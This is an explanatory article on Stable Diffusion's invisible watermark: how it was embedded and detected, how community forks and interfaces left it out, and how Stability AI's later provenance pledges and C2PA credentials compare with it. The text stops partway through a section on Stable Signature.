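# The Stable Diffusion watermark: how it worked, how open-source users dropped it, and what Stability AI did next

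## What the watermark was and how it worked

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developers released the model itself online on 22 August 2022, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it and run it at home. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called this the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E. The main program that came with the model hid the text "StableDiffusionV1" in the pixels of the pictures it saved, as an invisible watermark that software can read but people should not notice.

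According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the project's leaders were Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes creative software, and Robin Rombach of a research group at LMU Munich that had earlier been the CompVis lab at Heidelberg University. Stability AI, a start-up, supplied the computing power, about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. The researchers thank the company for "a generous compute donation" in the README of their code repository, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion*. Esser committed the watermark code to that repository, so "Stability AI's watermark" is shorthand, at least for the first version. Stability AI put the same kind of mark into its own repository three months later.

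The release had two parts. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, a file of a few gigabytes. The sampling script is the program that loads the weights, turns a written prompt into an image and saves the file. Only the script added the watermark, so running the same weights in other software produced images of the same quality without a watermark, unless that software added one too. Methods that train the model itself to produce a watermark came later; *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes one. CompVis did not expect its own script to be the main way of using the model. The README offers it as a "reference" and points to Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, where the researchers expected more active development.

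### From prompt to saved file

The watermark was added to the script only when the model was released to the public. Before then, researchers could get the weights on request, under a licence that forbade passing them on. The commit *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'* (Esser, undated) added a filter for explicit images to the script, but no watermark. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) added the watermark and replaced the research-only terms with a new licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which bears the date of the public release. Images that researchers had already made with the earlier script carry no watermark.

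The script in question is txt2img.py, which makes an image from text alone. When it starts, it loads the watermark's payload, meaning the bits the mark will carry. "StableDiffusionV1" has 17 characters, and at eight bits each that is 136 bits. Then, for each batch of images:

1. The model works out the image in a compressed form and decodes it into ordinary pixels.
2. The safety checker, a separate classifier, looks for sexually explicit content. Where it finds some, the script swaps the image for a stock picture, a file named "rick.jpeg", scaled to the same size.
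3. A function of a few lines passes the image to the watermarking library, which writes the payload into it.
4. The script saves the result as a PNG file.

Because of this order, the stock picture goes through step 3 and gets a watermark identifying it as Stable Diffusion's work, even though no model generated it. The script also saves a grid of all the images from a run. It builds the grid from unmarked copies, then watermarks the grid as one picture.

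Command-line options let users skip saving individual images or the grid, but none turned off the watermark or the safety checker. Users had to edit the file to remove either one, which was easy, and the makers of many modified copies did so.

The watermark was invisible in the picture, but each run printed a line about the watermark encoder, with a link to the library. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the licence and a safety checker whose settings users can readily adjust, but it does not mention a watermark.

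CompVis also published a second script, img2img.py, which reworks an existing picture to fit a prompt and had neither safeguard. The programmer cmdr2 (2022) compared the code of versions 1 and 2 line by line in November of that year, and the comparison shows that the version 1 img2img script saved its images directly, without calling the watermark function. Users could therefore produce unmarked images even with the unmodified official code. A mark would arguably have mattered most on these images, since img2img can start from a photograph of a real person or event.

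Stability AI released version 2 from its own repository on 24 November 2022, and both scripts now added a watermark, with the shorter text "SDV2". Stability AI also removed the safety checker from the text-to-image script. The README, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), mentions efforts to keep explicit material out of the training data but still advises against building products on the weights without further safety measures.

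### How dwtDct hides a bit

The script hides the watermark using a free Python library, *invisible-watermark*, and the library's default method, dwtDct. The name combines the abbreviations of two standard image-processing operations, the discrete wavelet transform and the discrete cosine transform.

Each pixel in an image file normally has a red, a green and a blue value. The library first converts these into one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour differences (U and V). In the developers' tests, it then changed only the U channel to protect picture quality, since people are much worse at seeing small errors in colour than in brightness.

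Next, one step of the wavelet transform splits a channel into a coarse version, half as wide and half as high, and the fine detail that version lacks. The cosine transform then describes each small block as a sum of wave patterns, with a number, called a coefficient, for how strongly each pattern is present. One coefficient is the block's average. The method leaves that one alone and slightly changes the largest of the others to store a single bit.

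The library's description does not spell out the change, but a common technique for watermarks of this family is rounding. Divide the number line into steps of 36, the scale in the library's tests, and allow two positions within each step, one for a 0 and one for a 1. If those positions lie a quarter and three quarters of the way along, a positive coefficient $c$ that has to carry the bit $b$ becomes

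$$c' = 36\left(\left\lfloor \frac{c}{36} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$$

A coefficient of 100, for example, lies in the step from 72 to 108. The method moves it to 81 to store a 0 or to 99 to store a 1. To read the bit back, software divides the stored value by 36 and checks whether the remainder is below or above 18. Here the remainder is 9 for a 0 and 27 for a 1, and the software doesn't need the original image. The stored value can drift by almost 9 in either direction before the bit flips, which lets the mark survive mild damage to the file. A bigger step would increase this margin but change the picture more visibly.

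Each block holds one bit, so an image can hold many copies of the payload. Suppose the method takes one wavelet step and uses four-by-four blocks. A 512 by 512 pixel image, the default size in version 1, shrinks to 256 by 256 and yields 64 × 64 = 4,096 blocks, enough for about 30 copies of a 136-bit payload. A decoder can average the copies, so the message can survive damage to part of the image.

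Stability AI later used shorter payloads, which leave room for more copies. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the larger model it released in mid-2023, the company replaced the text with a fixed string of 48 bits.

| Model | Payload | Bits | Copies in a 512 by 512 image, on the same assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | "StableDiffusionV1" | 136 | about 30 |
| Version 2 | "SDV2" | 32 | 128 |
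| SDXL | fixed bit string | 48 | about 85 |

### What the mark could survive

The library's developers published a small set of tests. They hid the eight-letter text "qingquan" (64 bits) in one picture of roughly 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, damaged the picture in various ways, and tried to read the text back. The frequency method, the family dwtDct belongs to, passed when they compressed the picture as a JPEG, added noise, changed the brightness, or covered parts of the picture. It failed when they cropped the picture, shrank it to half size, or rotated it by 30 degrees.

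Cropping or resizing an image can make the watermark unreadable because the decoder has to divide the image into the same blocks as the encoder did, in the same order. A crop can shift the grid, and a resize changes how much of the image falls into each block, so the decoder measures coefficients that the encoder didn't set. This is a problem online because websites routinely shrink the images people upload.

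The same library included a sturdier method, RivaGAN, which uses a neural network. It also survived the crop, though not the resize or the rotation. RivaGAN took about five seconds to mark the test picture on an ordinary processor, while dwtDct took a third of a second. At 600 by 600 pixels, dwtDct needed only 70 milliseconds, a small addition to the few seconds Stable Diffusion took to make an image.

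The tests also gave the method easier conditions than Stable Diffusion did. On the assumptions above, the test picture had room for about 500 copies of its 64-bit text, while a version 1 image had room for 30 copies of a text more than twice as long. The tests used only one picture, with a pass or a fail for each kind of damage, which is thin evidence. The developers don't promise a perfect reading even from an unaltered file. They call the library experimental and list as a known defect that every method in it does badly on screenshots of web pages and on posters with a uniform background. Many of the flat, poster-like illustrations that people ask an image model for would fall into that last group.

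### Reading the mark

CompVis supplied an 18-line detection script along with the watermark. It reads 136 bits from an image, tries to turn them into text, and prints the text, or the word "null" if the bits do not form valid characters. An exact match requires all 136 bits to be correct. If each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, that happens only about a quarter of the time ($0.99^{136} \approx 0.25$). A single wrong bit can turn "StableDiffusionV1" into "StableDiffusimnV1", which a person would probably recognize but a program searching for the exact text would miss. False alarms are practically impossible, since an ordinary photograph will not yield the exact 17 characters by accident.

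The version 2 detection script looked for a watermark of the wrong length. The copy that Qodo's *Testing Image Watermark Detection Implementation in Stable Diffusion* reproduces from Stability AI's repository reads 136 bits, but "SDV2" has only 32. The script is identical to the CompVis one, so Stability AI probably carried it over without adjusting it. If the decoder averages repeated copies of the watermark, it should print gibberish even when the watermark is intact. Since 136 is four times 32 with 8 left over, each pass starts one letter later than the last, and the decoder blends S, D, V and 2 together. Anyone who set the length to 32 could still read the watermark.

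Counting matching bits is a more forgiving way to detect a mark. The software reads 48 bits from an image, compares them with SDXL's fixed string and reports how many agree. A marked image with a few reading errors might score 45. An unmarked image has no message to read, but the software still extracts 48 bits from it, and some will agree by luck. If those bits were random, like tosses of a fair coin, the score would follow a binomial distribution:

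$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ matches}) = \sum_{i=k}^{48} \binom{48}{i}\, 2^{-48}$$

Unmarked images would score 24 on average. Nearly a quarter of them (23.5%) would score 27 or more, so a score in that range isn't evidence of a watermark. About 3 in 10 million would score 41 or more. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed watermarks.

The bits read from a real photograph, however, are not independent like coin tosses, because neighbouring blocks resemble each other. In a clear sky or a white wall, the coefficient is nearly the same from block to block, so the bits come out in runs. The payload is also lopsided. SDXL's string has 27 ones and 21 zeros, so an unmarked image whose blocks all read as 1 would match 27 of the 48 bits. The binomial figures are therefore a starting point, and a threshold that people will rely on has to be set by running the detector on a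 large set of real photographs and counting the false matches.

### What the mark was for

The only purpose CompVis gave for the watermark in the README was to help viewers "identify the images as machine-generated". Stability AI repeated the wording for version 2. Checking a picture took some skill, because the viewer had to install the Python library and run the detection script on the file.

Early users suggested online that the mark had a second purpose, which was to keep Stable Diffusion's output out of the training data for later models. Developers collect billions of training images from the web, and a model trained on earlier models' output may pick up their faults. Neither README mentions this purpose, so it is better treated as the users' explanation than as the developers' stated aim. Filtering out marked images was feasible, at least in computing time. The library's developers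 measured 60 milliseconds to read a mark from a 600 by 600 image. At that speed, checking five billion images would take one processor nine or ten years, or a thousand processors less than four days.

The watermark also doesn't need to be as reliable for the second purpose. A filter that catches half the machine-made pictures still leaves a cleaner training set than no filter. But a viewer who checks a single picture and gets "null" learns very little, because the picture may be a photograph, a Stable Diffusion image that a website has shrunk, an img2img output, or an image from a copy of the software whose maker removed the watermark.

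## How forks and interfaces dropped the watermark and the safety checker

The script added the watermark and ran the safety checker as separate steps, so programmers got unmarked, unfiltered images from the same weights by leaving those steps out. Some deleted the steps from a copy of the script, and others wrote new software without them.

When software skips the marking step, the image holds no message to damage or recover. A stronger method than dwtDct would have made no difference here if it had also run as a separate step at the end. A sturdier mark would make it harder to erase the watermark from a finished picture, for instance by shrinking or cropping the image.

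### The first forks

A fork is a changed copy of a published code base, maintained by someone else. Programmers soon published many forks of the Stable Diffusion script, with features the original lacked. Some had a web page with buttons in place of a command line. Others ran on Apple's chips or on computers without a graphics card, repaired distorted faces, or enlarged the picture. The compiler of one community list wrote that most forks seemed to remove the safety classifier, and warned that this was risky for public services such as Discord bots. This was an impression, not an audit, and the list did not mention the watermark.

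Dropping the safety checker saved graphics memory and time. InvokeAI is a free interface that grew out of one of the early forks. According to its help page *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, published in November 2022 and last updated in July 2023, the checker took 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that version 1.5 of the model needed. It would not run on cards with less than 6 gigabytes, and it added about a second per image. One popular fork existed mainly to fit the model onto small graphics cards, so its maintainer had good reason to save that memory.

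Adding the watermark took far less computation, only a fraction of a second on the CPU, but some of the new features would have spoiled it anyway. Enlarging a picture after marking it would probably have made the mark unreadable, since dwtDct does not survive resizing. One fork enlarged each picture, reworked it in small pieces with img2img and blended the pieces together. To keep the mark readable, its programmer would have had to add the watermark last.

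### The warning in AUTOMATIC1111's settings

AUTOMATIC1111 is the username of a programmer whose web interface became one of the most popular ways to run Stable Diffusion, and people also use the name for the interface. For a time, the interface's settings included an option called "Do not add watermark to images". The option was off by default, so the interface was nominally set to watermark images. A note attached to the option warned that anyone who left out the watermark "may be behaving in an unethical manner".

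The option disappeared in version 1.1.0, in spring 2023. A contributor, space-nuko, proposed the deletion in *Remove "do not add watermark to images" option*, and the maintainer, AUTOMATIC1111, accepted it in *Merge pull request #8847 from space-nuko/remove-watermark-option*. The change deleted three lines: the option, its warning, and the entry that installed the invisible-watermark library along with the interface.

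It did not remove any code that wrote a watermark. Such code would have stopped working on new installations once the library was gone, so most likely there was none left and the option no longer did anything. It is unclear how long the option had had no effect. If this reading is right, a user who heeded the warning in early 2023 and left the box unticked was still saving unmarked pictures.

### InvokeAI and Diffusers

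InvokeAI left the watermark off by default but encouraged users to turn it on if they planned to share their images online. The team argued, as early users had, that the mark would help keep generated pictures out of later models' training data. It also told users that the watermark made files somewhat larger and that some people had reported lower image quality.

When a user did switch the watermark on, the software wrote the text "InvokeAI" into the picture instead of "StableDiffusionV1". A program that looked only for the original text would have missed these images, even though they came from the same model and carried the same kind of mark. Filtering marked pictures out of a training set would have required a list of the payloads in use and their lengths.

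Users could also turn the safety checker on and off in InvokeAI's settings. When it was on, it blurred flagged pictures and added a warning icon. The team preferred the name "NSFW Checker" to "safety checker" because the checker sometimes flagged innocent pictures and often missed violent ones. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and likewise found that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore.

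Hugging Face's Diffusers library also included the safety checker. In October 2022, version 0.5.1 made it simpler to switch off. A poster in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a fast.ai programming course, told the class about the change. The poster said the setting was for experiments and research, and asked people not to use it in anything public-facing because they might breach the licence they had accepted.

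### SDXL and the red dots

When Hugging Face added SDXL support to Diffusers in mid-2023, it included a watermark that used the fixed 48-bit string from Stability AI's own code. At first, Diffusers stopped with an error if the watermarking library was missing. The watermarking step skipped images less than 256 pixels wide, which the library could not mark.

Users soon complained about the watermark. One opened an issue titled *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images* after running SDXL 0.9, the research preview, twice with the prompt "a juicy burger with fries" and the same random seed. The user had left the watermark out of one run, so the two pictures should have differed only in the watermark. Zooming in showed stray coloured pixels in the marked picture. The user had first reported this to the Diffusers project, where a developer suggested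 telling Stability AI.

In late July 2023, yekta reported in *Visible red dots all over the image* that the dots were plainly visible without zooming in. Example images in Hugging Face's documentation had the same dots. At first yekta took them for a bug, partly because the watermark was supposed to be invisible. Another user replied that the dots vanished when the software skipped the watermarking step. Converting the image to JPEG also made them much fainter.

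SDXL 1.0 had a separate flaw that was easy to confuse with the dots. *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts*, a blog post from soon after the release, traced green and violet patterns along edges to the decoder, the part of the model that turns its compressed picture into pixels. Some people on social media suspected a deliberate watermark, and Stability AI's staff had not commented. The patterns came from the model's weights, so switching software did not remove them. The blogger trained a small neural network to detect them, and it recognised 187 of 200 pictures that had gone through the 1.0 decoder. Stability AI also released a version of the model with the older decoder, which did not produce the visible patterns.

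A patch release of Diffusers soon let users switch the watermark off. Hugging Face's *Stable diffusion XL*, a Korean version of the documentation, still recommended watermarking so that later applications could recognise the images as synthetic, but said users could disable it if they had other ways to distribute images safely. From then on, Diffusers watermarked SDXL images if the watermarking library was installed, and otherwise ran without adding a watermark.

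The dots also appeared in projects that other people built on SDXL, where some users saw them as an unexplained defect. In *pink or green/orange dots in generated images*, a user of SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of the model, asked where the dots came from. A reply pointed to the Diffusers watermark, and the user agreed that it seemed to be the cause. In *生成的图片为什么什么出现红色、蓝色的点?*, a user of a comic-making program asked about red and blue dots and got the same answer, along with a way to remove the watermark.

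### One user's attempt to read the marks

The watermark could be hard for software to read even when people could see it. A commenter on the burger complaint generated ten SDXL pictures of a dog with Diffusers and tried to read the 48 bits back. Some pictures matched only 27 bits, which can easily happen by chance. The commenter later posted fuller code, which matched all 48 bits in almost every picture.

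The commenter did not say what had changed, but the second version of the code includes a note that the picture must be in red-green-blue order. Mixing up the colour channels is an easy mistake with a method that hides its bits in colour, so the low scores may have come from an error in reading the watermarks rather than a fault in the watermarks themselves.

The same commenter then requested five dog pictures from Hugging Face's hosted service, which runs the model on the company's computers. Almost all of these matched only 21 bits. A decoder gets that score if it reads a 0 in every position, since SDXL's string has 21 zeros. An unmarked picture in smooth colours could well produce this result, because its colour coefficients lie close to zero.

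The service may instead have marked the images and then compressed them. In one of the commenter's earlier tests, JPEG compression had cut the share of matching bits from 85% to 56%. These tests came from one person, who used one kind of prompt and a handful of pictures.

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) generated images through Hugging Face's hosted service, using the web forms on its model pages. They also found no watermark in images from SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. It appears that Hugging Face's library marked SDXL images when the watermarking software was installed, while the company's hosted service returned images without a readable mark. The servers may not have had the software installed, but neither the commenter nor the researchers established the cause.

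### Why users turned the mark off

The complaint about image quality had the best evidence, since anyone could compare two pictures made from the same seed, with and without the watermark. The user yekta found it strange to spend millions of dollars on a model that makes beautiful images and then spoil them in the last step. Users gave other reasons in the comments on *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*.

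A master's student objected to the extra software and to the watermark's possible effect on research data. The student had used earlier versions of Stable Diffusion to make training pictures for image classifiers, and found out about the watermarking library only when SDXL failed to run without it. The student worried that the watermark would add invisible patterns that a classifier might pick up. This concern about method seems reasonable to me, because if every synthetic picture in a training set has a pattern that no real photograph has, a classifier can learn the pattern instead of the subject.

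Another commenter read draft rules from the US Copyright Office to mean that nobody owns an AI image until a human reworks it, and that whoever reworks it may then remove any mark. The commenter gave the example of a game studio whose artists paint over generated pictures and do not want leftover dots in the finished game. This was a layperson's view of unsettled law, but the complaint about leftover dots would apply even if that view were wrong.

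The same commenter suspected that the watermark was meant to track users, and compared it to the yellow dots that many laser printers hide on every page. But those dots can identify a particular printer, whereas SDXL's 48 bits are the same in every image and contain nothing about who made it.

Other users wanted the watermark, or at least a better one. yekta thought it had a meaningful purpose and would have preferred not to bypass it if it had been invisible. Another user in that discussion pointed to digital artists' concerns about image models. In the burger discussion, a commenter thought Diffusers wasn't marking img2img pictures, called this a bug and offered to report it, but Patrick von Platen, a Diffusers developer, replied that Diffusers marked those pictures too.

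Von Platen also suggested replacing the method with Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise that the model starts from instead of changing pixels afterwards. But the surrounding software supplies the starting noise, so a programmer could have left out that pattern too.

All these views come from a few public threads. Users who don't mind an invisible watermark rarely start threads about it, so the threads are good evidence of what the objections were but not of how many users shared them.

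### Later models and current defaults

Stability AI appears to have dropped the watermark from its own public code with the next generation of models. In June 2024 it published *Stable Diffusion 3 Micro-Reference Implementation*, a deliberately small program for running Stable Diffusion 3. That October it published a successor, *Stable Diffusion 3.5*, which runs both that model and version 3.5. In the successor's README, the company describes the code as containing everything needed for simple use apart from the weights, and lists neither a watermark nor a safety checker among the contents. The README may be incomplete, but Stability AI did mention the watermark in the one for version 2.

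Neither ComfyUI nor AUTOMATIC1111's interface included the watermark in 2023, according to *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts*. In ComfyUI, people build an image by connecting processing steps on screen. Stability AI refers users to it for other ways to run the models, and some of the company's reference code came from work on ComfyUI.

By default, ComfyUI saves the full settings for a picture inside the PNG file, as a commenter on the burger complaint pointed out. Anyone with the original file can therefore see how its maker produced the picture. Ordinary metadata like this is easy to delete, and social media platforms often strip it from uploads.

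The SDXL default in Diffusers had not changed by version 0.38.0, in 2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL* explains that the software adds the watermark if the watermarking library is installed, unless the user chooses otherwise. The same program and weights can therefore produce watermarked images on one computer and unmarked images on another. Hugging Face lists no safety checker among SDXL's components.

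Services that other companies build on these models apply the watermark just as unevenly. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators, making at least two pictures with each, and found invisible watermarks in eight. Two of the eight were Google's and Stability AI's own services. The other six did not disclose the mark, which the researchers detected with the open-source library that Stability AI uses. Five of those six marked only some of the pictures. Many other services that relied on models from Stability AI, or from the newer developer Black Forest Labs, produced no detectable mark.

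Those figures count services rather than pictures, so a service with millions of users counts the same as one with a few hundred. Nobody appears to have measured what share of Stable Diffusion images kept the watermark. According to the blog post on SDXL's decoder, most images in circulation lack it. That is plausible, since some popular interfaces never add it, but the post includes no figures. Testing a large sample of pictures from the web would not settle the question, because a decoder cannot distinguish a picture that lost its watermark during upload from one that never had it.

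## What Stability AI promised for its hosted service

Stability AI also runs its models on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send a prompt and get back a picture. In May 2023 the company began telling US senators that it was working on ways to mark these pictures. By the end of that year it said it was marking them with signed data in the file and an invisible watermark in the pixels. In 2025 it acknowledged that it had built nothing comparable into the models people download.

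### Why a hosted service can mark every picture

API customers never handle the weights or the sampling script. Stability AI's computers generate the finished file from the prompt, so customers cannot skip the marking step by editing the code, as people did with the 2022 script.

According to Stability AI's developer documentation, *StabilityAI REST API*, the service already blurs any picture that breaks the content rules before sending it back.

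The API also offers Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights anyone can download, so the company controls the marking only of images generated on its own servers.

The company's control ends when it delivers the file. Many API customers are businesses with their own apps, which may shrink or convert a picture before anyone sees it. The documentation's introductory descriptions of the image services do not mention signed data or watermarks, so a developer who read only those descriptions could discard the marks without knowing they were there.

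### The promises of 2023

On 13 May 2023 Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, wrote to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law. In the letter, Stability AI (2023) said that it "is implementing" content authenticity standards and that images from its hosted services "can include" metadata showing that AI helped make them. This wording left open whether every image would include the metadata. A footnote named the standard as C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. The metadata it defines is publicly called Content Credentials.

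Ben Brooks, then the company's head of public policy, testified at a Senate hearing on AI and copyright on 12 July. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, kept the phrase "can include", added "imperceptible watermarks" to the plan, and specified that the metadata would give the model and its version number.

Two months later, the company joined pledges that the Biden administration had negotiated with AI developers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Stability among the eight that signed on 12 September. The signatories agreed to develop "provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content, and tools that let people check whether a company's system had made a particular file.

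The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied this pledge only to models more powerful than the best one a company already had, and only to systems introduced after the company had developed its marking method. It also exempted content that people could easily tell from reality. The pledge therefore did not cover SDXL or the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

It is less clear whether the pledge covered later downloadable models. The marking pledge refers to "publicly available systems" and makes no exception for open releases, but the introduction recognises that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role. If the pledge did cover downloadable models, Stability AI would have fallen short of it by releasing a more powerful model in 2024 without any marking. Otherwise, marking the hosted version was enough.

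On 1 November 2023, in a product announcement mostly about other things, Stability AI reported for the first time that it had "integrated Content Credentials and invisible watermarking" for images made through the API. The date is inferred from DailyAI's *Stability AI previews enhanced generative image and 3D tools* (2023).

On 29 November Brooks repeated this to senators at one of a series of meetings on AI policy. His *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* used the words "we apply" instead of the earlier "can include". He said the marks would help social media platforms and search engines recognise AI-made pictures before spreading them further.

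### The pledges of 2024 and the 2025 report

Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, lists Stability AI among the 20 companies that signed an accord on deceptive election content at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) committed the companies to supporting technology for identifying realistic AI images or certifying where content came from, and this work "could include" watermarks or signed metadata. The commitments ran only through 2024.

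That September, many signatories described their work in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. OpenAI, for instance, reported adding C2PA data to all images from DALL-E 3. The update has no entry for Stability AI, but that does not show the company had stopped marking images.

Stability AI made its broadest promise in April 2024, as part of an effort to prevent AI-generated child abuse material. Thorn (2024), a child-protection nonprofit that led the effort, named it among the companies taking part. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI undertakes to include provenance by default in "any image or video that our models output". Read literally, that covers images made with downloaded weights. Elsewhere in the document, the company commits only to "considering" invisible signals, where technically feasible.

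The company had also promised yearly reports on its progress. In the first, covering April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI said that it attached signed C2PA data to images, video and WAV audio from the API, giving the model's name and version. It said that it had not implemented provenance for content generated by its openly released models, and that this needed further work. The lack of provenance for the open models fell short of what the company had literally promised a year earlier.

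Stability AI wrote in the report that watermarking methods other than C2PA had degraded its images, much as SDXL users had complained, but it did not say whether the API still used an invisible watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested pictures from the company's service and found one, which is some outside evidence that the API used it for a time.

Thorn did not check Stability AI's account of the signed data. For Thorn's progress report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), companies could answer a survey or supply a link to a report of their own, and Thorn did not audit any of the answers or reports. Stability AI supplied a link.

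In November 2026, Stability AI still described itself on its safety page, *Stable Safety*, as "implementing" C2PA for its hosted services. It had used the same word in May 2023, and had reported the work as done in between. The page may be out of date, but a visitor could not tell from it whether the API marks every picture.

| Date | Document | What it covers | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
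| May 2023 | Letter to senators | Images from hosted services | C2PA | Under way |
| July 2023 | Senate testimony | Images from the API | C2PA and invisible watermark | Under way |
| September 2023 | White House commitments | Realistic images, video and audio from future, more powerful models | Provenance data, watermark or both | Planned |
| 1 November 2023 | Product announcement | Images from the API | C2PA and invisible watermark | Reported as done |
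| 29 November 2023 | Insight Forum statement | Images from the company's own interfaces | Provenance metadata and invisible watermark | Reported as done |
| February 2024 | Munich accord | Realistic AI-made election content | Left to each company | Planned |
| April 2024 | Child-safety principles | Any image or video from the company's models | Left open | Planned |
| 2025 | Transparency report | Images, video and WAV audio from the API | C2PA | Reported as done |
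| November 2026 | Safety page | Content from hosted services | C2PA | Under way |

### What a signed credential proves

A C2PA credential is a signed statement stored inside the file. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one. Using the terms that Black Forest Labs defines in *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, the process runs roughly as follows:

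1. The service writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One might give the model's name, and another might record that an AI model made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, leaving out the space where the credential itself will go, and adds that hash to the assertions.
3. It writes a summary, called the claim, which refers to each assertion by its hash.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key that only the company holds. It then stores the whole package, called the manifest, in the file with a certificate that identifies the company.
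5. A person who receives the file opens it in a C2PA-compatible program. The program checks the signature against the certificate, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

If everything matches, the reader knows that whoever holds Stability AI's key signed those statements about exactly this file. The 2022 watermark gave no such assurance, because anyone could use the free library to write "StableDiffusionV1" into a real photograph and make it look machine-made. Faking a Stability AI credential would require the company's secret key or a certificate that wrongly carried its name.

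The signature does not make the statements true, so the reader still has to trust the company to describe its own pictures correctly. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which builds C2PA tools, made a related point to the same Senate forum as Brooks. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared credentials to a nutrition label, saying they help people judge what they see but do not instantly show whether it is true or false.

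Suppose a news editor receives a picture of a flooded street. If the file has a valid Stability AI credential, the editor can be confident that the picture came from the company's service. If someone repaints part of the picture and leaves the old credential in place, the hashes will not match and the program will report a problem. But a screenshot of the picture is a new file with no credential and no sign that the original had one.

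The editor would see the same thing with a real photograph, a picture from a downloaded model, or an API picture that had lost its data. Ibrahim said in 2023 that most social media platforms stripped such data from uploads, but by September 2024 LinkedIn was labelling posts that carried Content Credentials and TikTok had begun reading them. A person who wants to deceive can still remove the data. Portnoff and Simpson note that C2PA's designers did not build it with that kind of misuse in mind.

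According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), in May 2026 the company added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to images that already carried C2PA data, so that some signal might survive a screenshot. When its public checker finds neither, OpenAI draws no conclusion about where the image came from.

Stability AI had announced the same combination of watermarking and signed metadata for its API in November 2023. A watermark can remain in the pixels after the metadata is gone, while signed metadata can hold more information and is much harder to forge.

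### The models outside the promise

Figures cited by Stability AI suggest that a marking system limited to its servers would miss many images. In his Insight Forum statement, Brooks said developers had downloaded the company's models over 100 million times, and that Stable Diffusion was behind "up to 80 percent of all AI-generated imagery". He took the download count from Hugging Face in November 2023 and the image share from *AI Image Statistics*, which Everypixel had published that August.

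Both figures are rough. The download count includes the company's language models and others, and one developer can download a model many times. The 80 percent is a maximum ("up to") and includes pictures made on hosted services as well as home computers. Brooks did not say what share came through Stability AI's own service, so the figures don't show how much the promise covered.

The company released its models anyway, arguing that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws and biases instead of trusting its developer, and that small firms can build on one without spending tens of millions of dollars on training. Another reason was that hospitals and banks can adapt such a model without sending confidential data to another company. In the May 2023 letter, Mostaque also warned against letting a few firms control critical technology.

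These are serious arguments for open release, but they do little for someone trying to work out where a picture came from.

Brooks acknowledged that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, and described four lines of defence:

- **The developer** filters the training data and adjusts the model before release.
- **The deployer**, meaning whoever runs the model as an app or service, filters prompts and pictures. Brooks put watermarks and provenance data here.
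- **The law** holds users responsible for fraud, harassment and other misuse.
- **Detection tools** elsewhere, for instance on social media, catch some of what gets through.

Only the first of these is built into the weights that people download. If the developer removes explicit pictures from the training data, that affects everyone who uses the model, although people can partly undo it with further training. Marking, in this scheme, depends on the deployer. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home is both the deployer and the user, so the person making a deceptive picture decides whether to mark it.

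Makers of software that people run at home can encourage marking through default settings. Invoke, the company behind InvokeAI, told Thorn that every image from both its paid service and its free software includes metadata on how the user made it. But Invoke also said it collects no usage data from the free version and cannot fully control how people use it, so for home users that claim describes only how the software is supposed to work.

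Stability AI's advice to lawmakers divided responsibility in the same way. In the May 2023 letter, it asked them to promote authenticity standards among "AI service and application providers" and to encourage social media platforms to use the resulting data. That November, Brooks urged caution about mandatory disclosure, audits and licensing, which he said would most burden the developers and researchers who share open models.

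## Marks inside the weights, licence terms and legal duties

Under the division of responsibility Brooks described, whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to mark its pictures. Developers could remove that choice by training the model to produce the mark, or they could forbid unmarked use in the licence. Governments could require marking by law. Each measure would have reached only some of the people who ran Stable Diffusion without a watermark.

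### How Stable Signature puts a mark in the decoder

Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and the French research institute Inria, cited Stable Diffusion as an example to avoid because a user could remove its watermark by disabling one line of code. Their method, Stable Signature, builds the watermark into the decoder, the part of the model that produces the pixels of every picture, so there is no separate marking step to delete.

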